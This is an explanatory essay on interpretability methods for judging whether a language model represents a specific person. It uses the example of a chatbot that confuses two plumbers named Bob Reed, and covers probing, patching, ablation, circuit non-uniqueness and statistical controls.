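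To test for use, Harding would reduce the information about the property in the activations, without changing other properties, and see whether the output gets worse. To test for misrepresentation, Harding would correct the information and see whether the output improves. Suppose a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. Changing them to represent the word as a noun, without altering anything else, should then improve the model's judgement.

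In the agency's case, the analyst would change the age in the component from the thirties to 61 and ask the chatbot when the plumber is likely to retire. If the answer improves, the component had misrepresented the older Bob's age. But the answer improves only if the question is about the older Bob. In Harding's framework, the task determines which Bob the question is about, because the chatbot's job is to deal with the agency's own plumber.

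*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to tying representation to a task because doing so makes claims about what a component represents less general. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion because misrepresentation alone doesn't explain a failure. The first objection has some force for models of people, since a component that was about Bob for scheduling repairs but not for sending Christmas cards would hardly be a model of him. Without a task, though, the analyst needs some other reason to measure success by the older Bob rather than the younger one, such as where the information came from.

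### Accuracy about whom?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria, each a matter of degree, for counting something in a language model as a belief.

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it gives consistent answers when the wording changes or when statements are combined.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across different subjects.
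- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to write.

Accuracy isn't enough to show that a component tracks the truth. An earlier study trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using only statements without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence isn't enough either, because a component that tracked what most Westerners believe could be just as consistent as one that tracked the truth.

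An analyst can adapt these criteria to the agency's component. The component should give the same answers about "Bob Reed" and "the plumber who mended the boiler in March", and supply facts about his health as well as his work. But to measure its accuracy, the analyst must first decide which Bob's facts to compare its answers with. If the analyst chooses whichever Bob gives the higher score, that will be the younger one, and the accuracy test will have become a test of which Bob the component fits best.

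Herrmann and Levinstein recommend starting with easy questions whose answers are settled, as someone learning an unknown language might start by asking whether it is raining. These may be the least informative questions for distinguishing two people with similar descriptions. The agency's component passes when tested with "Is Bob a plumber?" and "Does he work in Leeds?", but the answers are the same for both men.

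### Profiles, and properties without a name

Rhee argues that reference is a "referential profile", a pattern of descriptions, distinctions, corrections and inferences that keeps people talking about the same thing, rather than a single link between a word and a thing. One name can belong to several profiles. For example, a model should complete sentences about the Louvre using the profile for Paris, France, and sentences about Texas using the one for Paris, Texas. People can't see what a speaker has in mind, so they judge whom the speaker means by whether the speaker can distinguish similar cases, accept corrections and recognise the same subject when it comes up again.

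Rhee treats Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature as evidence that networks contain such profiles, because amplifying it steers the model towards the bridge in many contexts. This shows that the feature affects the output, but a feature for "famous landmarks of San Francisco" might have some of the same effects. Rhee's emphasis on corrections is more useful for the two Bobs, since it suggests telling the chatbot that it has mixed them up.

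*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) distinguishes experimental identification from semantic interpretation, which analysts tend to conflate. Identifying a component experimentally means being able to locate it, tell when it is active and change it with predictable effects, while interpreting it semantically means being able to say what it represents. Analysts can do the first without the second, and the paper suggests that some components may represent distinctions for which people have no concept.

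They offer this as a possibility to investigate, not a finding, but a milder version could easily affect person models. The agency's component might respond to people who write in slang, answer within the hour and dislike filling in forms, a group nobody has a word for. If the older Bob is the only member of that group among the agency's contacts, an analyst looking for Bob would label the component "Bob", and the ablation would work as predicted even though the label was wrong.

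### Testing the semantic link

Armstrong required Alice's model to have a semantic link to her experience of Bob, but left the link vague. The theories suggest several ways to test for such a link.

An analyst can check whether a component supplies facts and episodes specific to one person. Suppose the analyst asks 20 questions about the older Bob, and 16 have the same answers for the younger Bob. A perfect model of the younger Bob would still score 80%. A component that contained only the facts the two men share, and got half of the other answers right by chance, would score 90%. The analyst should therefore score the four distinguishing questions separately, and preferably write many more. Questions about episodes are particularly useful, because two plumbers may both own dogs, but only one mended the agency's boiler on 3 March.

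The next test is whether the component changes with new evidence about the person. The analyst tells the chatbot in one run that the man who mended the boiler has moved to York, and in a separate run that the other Bob Reed has moved there. A model of the older Bob should change only in the first run. The analyst can also correct an old error by telling the chatbot that the dog belongs to the other Bob. If the component then no longer links the older Bob to the dog but still links him to the boiler repair, it functions as a correctable record of one man.

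A component may be about a person even if it does not change when the model is given news about them. A neuron that adds stored facts about Obama may keep adding the same facts after a user reports news about him, because the model might keep the news elsewhere and combine the two later. In that case, the analyst would have to retrain the model on the news or look for the change in later layers.

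The analyst can also describe a similar person and see whether the component stays inactive. The best texts show whether the component responds to a person's description or to his history. One might describe a man in his thirties who has a dog and has never worked for the agency, and another the 61-year-old who has a cat and mended the agency's boiler. A component follows the description if it responds only to the first text, and the older Bob's history with the agency if it responds only to the second. The analyst should try both texts with and without the name, in case the component responds only to "Bob Reed".

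An analyst can test a component's function by changing what training rewards. Suppose both Bobs write to the agency under the same name and from a shared address. One version of the training rewards treating them the same, and the other rewards treating them differently. If separate components for the two men develop only in the second version, those components probably exist because they help tell the men apart. This test is feasible with a small network but barely feasible with a large commercial model.

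Some combinations of results would mean different things under different theories. Suppose the agency's component gets every distinguishing question wrong but changes only with news about the older Bob. Under the causal theory, it is a bad model of the older Bob. The same could be true under Millikan's theory if the component had helped the chatbot deal with him. Under the best-fit theory, it is a good model of the younger Bob that someone keeps updating with news about the older one.

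Evans may have wanted more than either result. He thought that learning to use someone's name is easy, but that thinking about a particular person requires being able to distinguish them from everyone else. Sainsbury (2025) argues that these views are in tension if using a name is enough for thinking about its bearer. The same question arises for a chatbot that uses the name "Bob Reed" correctly in every message but can't tell the two men apart. It can refer to the older Bob, in the sense that its use of the name traces back to him, and still have no component that picks him out.

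## When several components fit, or none does

The letting agency's analyst had one component that could have been a model of either of two people. More often, an analyst is looking for the model of one person and finds several components that might be it, or none. In the earlier cases, the components researchers found varied greatly in size.

| Person | What researchers found | Where |
|---|---|---|
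| Barack Obama, in Qwen2.5-7B | One neuron | Layer 2, at his name |
| Angela Merkel, in Llama 3.1 8B | Several layers, often not consecutive | At her name |
| Jennifer Aniston, in a patient's brain | One cell, probably among millions that respond to her | Hippocampus |
| A chatbot's user | 128 numbers, mostly the same for every user | One layer, at the end of the conversation |
| Bob, in the story about a bottle | Matching copies of "first character" | At the word "beer" and at the end of the prompt |

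Some of this variety comes from the search methods. The search for Obama's neuron ranked neurons one at a time, so it could only return single neurons. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* acknowledges that the search may miss codes that several neurons share. The chatbot's picture of its user has 128 numbers because the researchers chose that size.

The scale of the search can also affect whether two components look separate. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared the circuits that language models use for different tasks. With one method, any two tasks in Gemma-2 models shared at least 62% of their larger parts, such as attention heads. The overlap in individual neurons was never above 12%. An analyst could therefore find that Bob and Carol share a component at one scale and have separate components at another.

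A component's boundary also has to specify which connections it includes. An attention head may send its output to fifty other parts, of which only three matter for Bob. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected parts, rather than only the connections a search had selected, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

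Finally, the analyst has to choose how well a component must work to count as sufficient. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, patched sets of attention heads and counted a set as sufficient if the model then gave the donor prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. GPT-2 small needed three heads. Five models with the same design, differing from each other only in their random starting weights, needed two each. At a 95% threshold, some of those five needed three.

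### Two sets of neurons that both pass

Analysts often use minimality and completeness to decide where a component ends. A component is minimal if it stops working when it loses any of its parts. It is complete if nothing outside it can do the same job. Analysts usually test completeness by switching the component off and checking whether the rest of the network does any better than chance.

Suppose three neurons push a network towards "Leeds" when someone asks where Bob lives. Neuron A adds 4, B adds 6 and C adds 4, and the network answers "Leeds" if the total is at least 10.

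| Neurons left on | Total | Answers "Leeds" |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 14 | Yes |
| A and B | 10 | Yes |
| B and C | 10 | Yes |
| A and C | 8 | No |
| B | 6 | No |
| A or C alone | 4 | No |

A and B together pass both tests. They produce the answer, neither can do so alone, and C can't do it without them. B and C together also pass, for the same reasons. B, the neuron both sets share, isn't enough alone, and the set of all three isn't minimal. The accurate description is "B, plus either A or C". An analyst who stopped after finding A and B would wrongly dismiss C as irrelevant.

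Showing that a component is as small as possible takes much more testing than showing that it works. One successful pair of heads proves that two are enough, but proving that one isn't enough requires testing each head on its own. In experiments on seven models, He and colleagues needed about 1,000 interventions to rule out every individual head and 100,000 to 300,000 to rule out every pair. They established an exact minimum size for six of 16 combinations of model and task. Recalling a country's capital took exactly two heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but three in both a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

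### Five coincidences in half a million neurons

The number of lucky finds in a large search is easy to estimate. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers of 18,944 neurons, or 530,432 in all. Suppose an irrelevant neuron has a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeming strongly tied to Obama on a few prompts. The expected number of such coincidences is

530,432 / 100,000 ≈ 5.3.

If the neurons behave independently, the chance of at least one coincidence is 99.5%. The best of half a million neurons is therefore likely to reach by chance a score that would be remarkable for a neuron chosen in advance.

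One remedy is a stricter threshold. To keep the risk of even one coincidence at 5%, each neuron would have to pass a test that irrelevant neurons pass only once in 10.6 million tries. An easier remedy is to choose the best neuron on one set of prompts and then test only that neuron on new ones. With only one candidate, a test that irrelevant neurons pass once in 20 tries keeps the risk at 5%.

He and colleagues used this approach for attention heads, which could form up to 10²⁶ sets. Counting only interventions made after the search had proposed a set, they confirmed 220 of 223 claims that a given number of heads was enough, with between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. They also measured how often the usual practice of estimating a circuit's accuracy on a batch of prompts and accepting the estimate would lead to false claims. When the best set of heads missed the threshold by half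 a percentage point, this practice still accepted a set 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

New prompts about Obama won't expose a neuron that responds to all US presidents. For that, the analyst needs prompts about the wrong person.

| What the neuron responds to | Prompts used in the search | New prompts about Obama | Prompts about other presidents |
|---|---|---|---|
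| Nothing relevant | High by luck | Low | Low |
| US presidents | High | High | High |
| Obama | High | High | Low |

The analyst can also repeat the whole search with an invented person. The best score from that search shows how high a component can score by chance.

### Methods that supply the answer themselves

A powerful probe can learn a task that the network never learned. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. In a control task, the analyst gives each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The network can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. To test a probe for facts about people, the analyst could toss a coin for each of 1,000 names and train a second probe to predict the results. If the probe for "lives in Leeds" scores 90% on new sentences about these people, and the probe for the coin tosses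 scores 88%, the first score is weak evidence that the network represents where anyone lives. Control tasks were part of a debate about probes that *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes as never settled.

Patching can also mislead by activating a path that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden neurons. In a version with made-up numbers, neurons 1 and 3 copy the input, and neuron 2 is always zero. The output is neuron 3 plus twice neuron 2, so neuron 1 doesn't affect it. An analyst patches along a direction made of equal parts of neurons 1 and 2.

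| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Donor run | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Original run after the patch | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The two runs differ by 4 at neuron 1, and the patch splits this difference between neurons 1 and 2, adding 2 to each. The output becomes 5, exactly as in the donor run, although the network really computes its output through neuron 3. The paper suggests removing the part of the direction that the rest of the network doesn't use, here neuron 1, and patching only what is left. Neuron 2 is zero in both runs, so this patch changes nothing, which exposes the illusion. Another check is whether neuron 2 ever varies in ordinary use.

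Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a related problem that the last check would miss. They imagine a language model with an extra neuron that registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no effect on anything. The model also has a direction that it normally uses to choose "are" over "is". A patch along a line halfway between the two would make it seem that the model uses plural verbs for women. They found real examples in verb agreement and two-digit addition. Similarly, a patch could combine a detector for Bob's name with a direction that promotes "Leeds", and the result would look like the network's knowledge of where he lives. Testing the patch on his job and his dog would help to expose this.

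Training a patch can also exaggerate its effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied methods that learn which part of a network's activations to patch. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching all 896 numbers just before the output moved the model's verdict on a film exactly as far as replacing the whole review. Patching a single direction, trained to change the verdict as much as possible, moved it three times as far. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of separate parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the activations must have pushed the verdict back by about twice the effect of patching all 896. When they instead trained the direction to match that full effect, most of the excess disappeared. An analyst who finds a "Bob direction" should therefore also patch all the activations at the same place, and shouldn't count a larger effect from the direction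 as stronger evidence.

### Backups that hide a component

Ablation has the opposite problem, because another component can take over the work of the one removed. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), one attention layer compensated when researchers switched off another during factual recall.

Suppose a component adds 10 to the network's score for "Leeds". When the analyst switches it off, a backup component's contribution rises from 1 to 8, so the score falls by only 3. If the analyst holds the backup at its normal value of 1 while switching the first component off, the score falls by the full 10. This shows what the first component normally contributes, but the analyst has to know which parts might compensate.

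Averages can hide this too. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that compensation varied greatly from one token to the next. Some heads had a clear direct effect on the output, but switching them off made little consistent difference. In other cases the model overcompensated, and its predictions improved. An analyst should therefore look at individual questions about Bob as well as the average score.

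### Eighty-five circuits for one logic gate

Even if an analyst avoids all these errors, several explanations may still fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned the logic function XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of simpler logic gates.

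They also first wrote down two ways to compute XOR, then searched the network for each. Both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 places. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations. This suggests that an analyst should choose components that explain many kinds of answer about Bob, although more than one may still fit.

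Language models show the same problem at a larger scale. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In GPT-2, they found two circuits that each chose the right name every time with the rest of the network switched off. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, with only 96 in common. With either circuit removed, the rest of the network did no better than chance. According to Chen and colleagues, both circuits are active in normal operation, so neither is a backup that turns on only after an ablation.

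The researchers searched for circuits with as little overlap as possible, and only 11 connections appeared in all 20 of them. Yet a circuit of just those 11 connections gave the right name more than 90% of the time, and three of them alone gave it 86.7% of the time. The researchers couldn't find an accurate circuit for the whole task without those three, but when they split the task by the order of the names, they could find one for each half. So a component could be necessary for the full range of questions about Bob without being necessary for any one kind.

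Circuits that look different may also do the same thing. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models copying sequences of common or rare words. The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but connections from one circuit worked for the other kind of word too. In the four larger models, a core that most of the circuits shared kept at least 99% of their performance. The method could detect real differences, because it distinguished two rules in small networks that used separate parts for each. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that small changes to the data or settings can produce very different circuits, and they recommend that researchers routinely report how stable their results are. An analyst who finds different circuits for Bob and Carol should therefore first check how much two searches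 for Bob differ.

### Any algorithm in any network

The choice of mapping between a network and an algorithm creates a more general problem. The researchers who tested an algorithm for the Bob and Carla stories looked for each variable in a linear subspace, but their method, causal abstraction, doesn't require the mapping to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it.

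The proof assumes that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, that for each possible answer every layer has some activation that produces it, and that the network has enough neurons to match the algorithm's steps. Under these conditions, the mapping can identify the network's input from the activations, perform the algorithm's computation itself, and then select activations that produce the required answer.

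The problem also arises in practice. In one experiment, a flexible mapping achieved a 100% match between an algorithm for the task with Mary and John and language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

One response is to allow only simple mappings. With linear mappings, the match improved as the model learned the task, as one would expect if the mapping reveals something the model learned. However, the 2026 work by Sutter and colleagues found its spurious features with linear mappings, so using simple mappings reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A good match also may not show where the network represents each variable. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), this can be true even when the network and the algorithm agree under every matching intervention. To locate the variables, an analyst must also assign each one its own part of the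 network, with no overlaps. This may be impossible for a network that uses the same parts for Bob and Carol.

Another response is to test the mapping on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, the match was poor. Testing on new names is useful for finding a general routine that handles people. An analyst looking for the model of Bob can't replace him with other people, but can test the mapping with new questions, languages and descriptions of him.

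Comparison with random networks offers a statistical standard. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain scan of a dead salmon that appeared to show activity because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for multiple tests. The analyst applies the same method to B networks with random weights and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

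With 99 random networks, p is 0.01 if none reaches the real network's score and 0.13 if 12 do. The flexible mapping scored 100% even on random networks, so it would get a p of 1. A low p suggests that training produced whatever the analyst found, but not that the finding concerns Bob. A network trained on the same texts with Bob left out would be a better comparison for testing that, although training one is rarely affordable for a large model.

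An analyst can also accept several explanations if they are equivalent. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) call two explanations equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To compare two networks, they make variants of each by changing parts that don't matter for the task. They then check whether each network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is 1 if there is no consistent difference and 0 if each network always resembles its own variants more.

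They tried this on networks with six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the list, and two counted duplicates. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with networks that counted. On the task with Mary and John, GPT-2 models scored 0.13 with Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies had also found different circuits in the two families. But this method compares how networks compute their answers, and two networks could compute them the same way for different people.

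Méloux and colleagues suggest that whether an explanation has to be unique depends on its purpose. If an analyst wants to predict or steer what a chatbot tells Bob, one of two equivalent components may be enough. But if Bob wants the company to delete its information about him, the analyst has to find both.

### When the system has no separate model of Bob

A failed search doesn't show that there is nothing to find. Qwen2.5-7B has about 141 billion pairs of neurons, so even an exhaustive search of single neurons covers very few of the possibilities. The search for a lasting record of a character's mood likewise used only linear probes. The analyst should first check that the method can find a model of a person in a system known to have one, such as a small network.

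An analyst has much stronger evidence that the system has no separate model of Bob if they can explain how it deals with him without one. For example, if the reference "first character" accounts for everything Llama does with Bob in the story about the bottle, there is no reason to suppose that Llama also has a separate model of him.

| What the analyst finds | What the system has instead of a separate model |
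|---|---|
| The same part serves Bob or Carol, depending on who comes first or who is speaking | A representation of a role |
| A part responds in the same way to anyone with Bob's age, job and education | A representation of a type of person |
| Bob's name activates a part, but the system has no reliable facts about him | A sign that the name is familiar |
| Facts about Bob stay at the words that stated them until a question requires them | Scattered information about Bob |

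How to read the last row depends partly on what counts as a model of Bob. The attention heads that retrieve Bob's walnut allergy also retrieve Carol's allergies from her conversations, so the only part specific to Bob is the information the chatbot stored when it read his words. Some people would still call this scattered information and the heads together the chatbot's model of Bob. For this row, an analyst should report that the chatbot uses information about Bob through general machinery, and say which layers, sizes and kinds of component the search covered.
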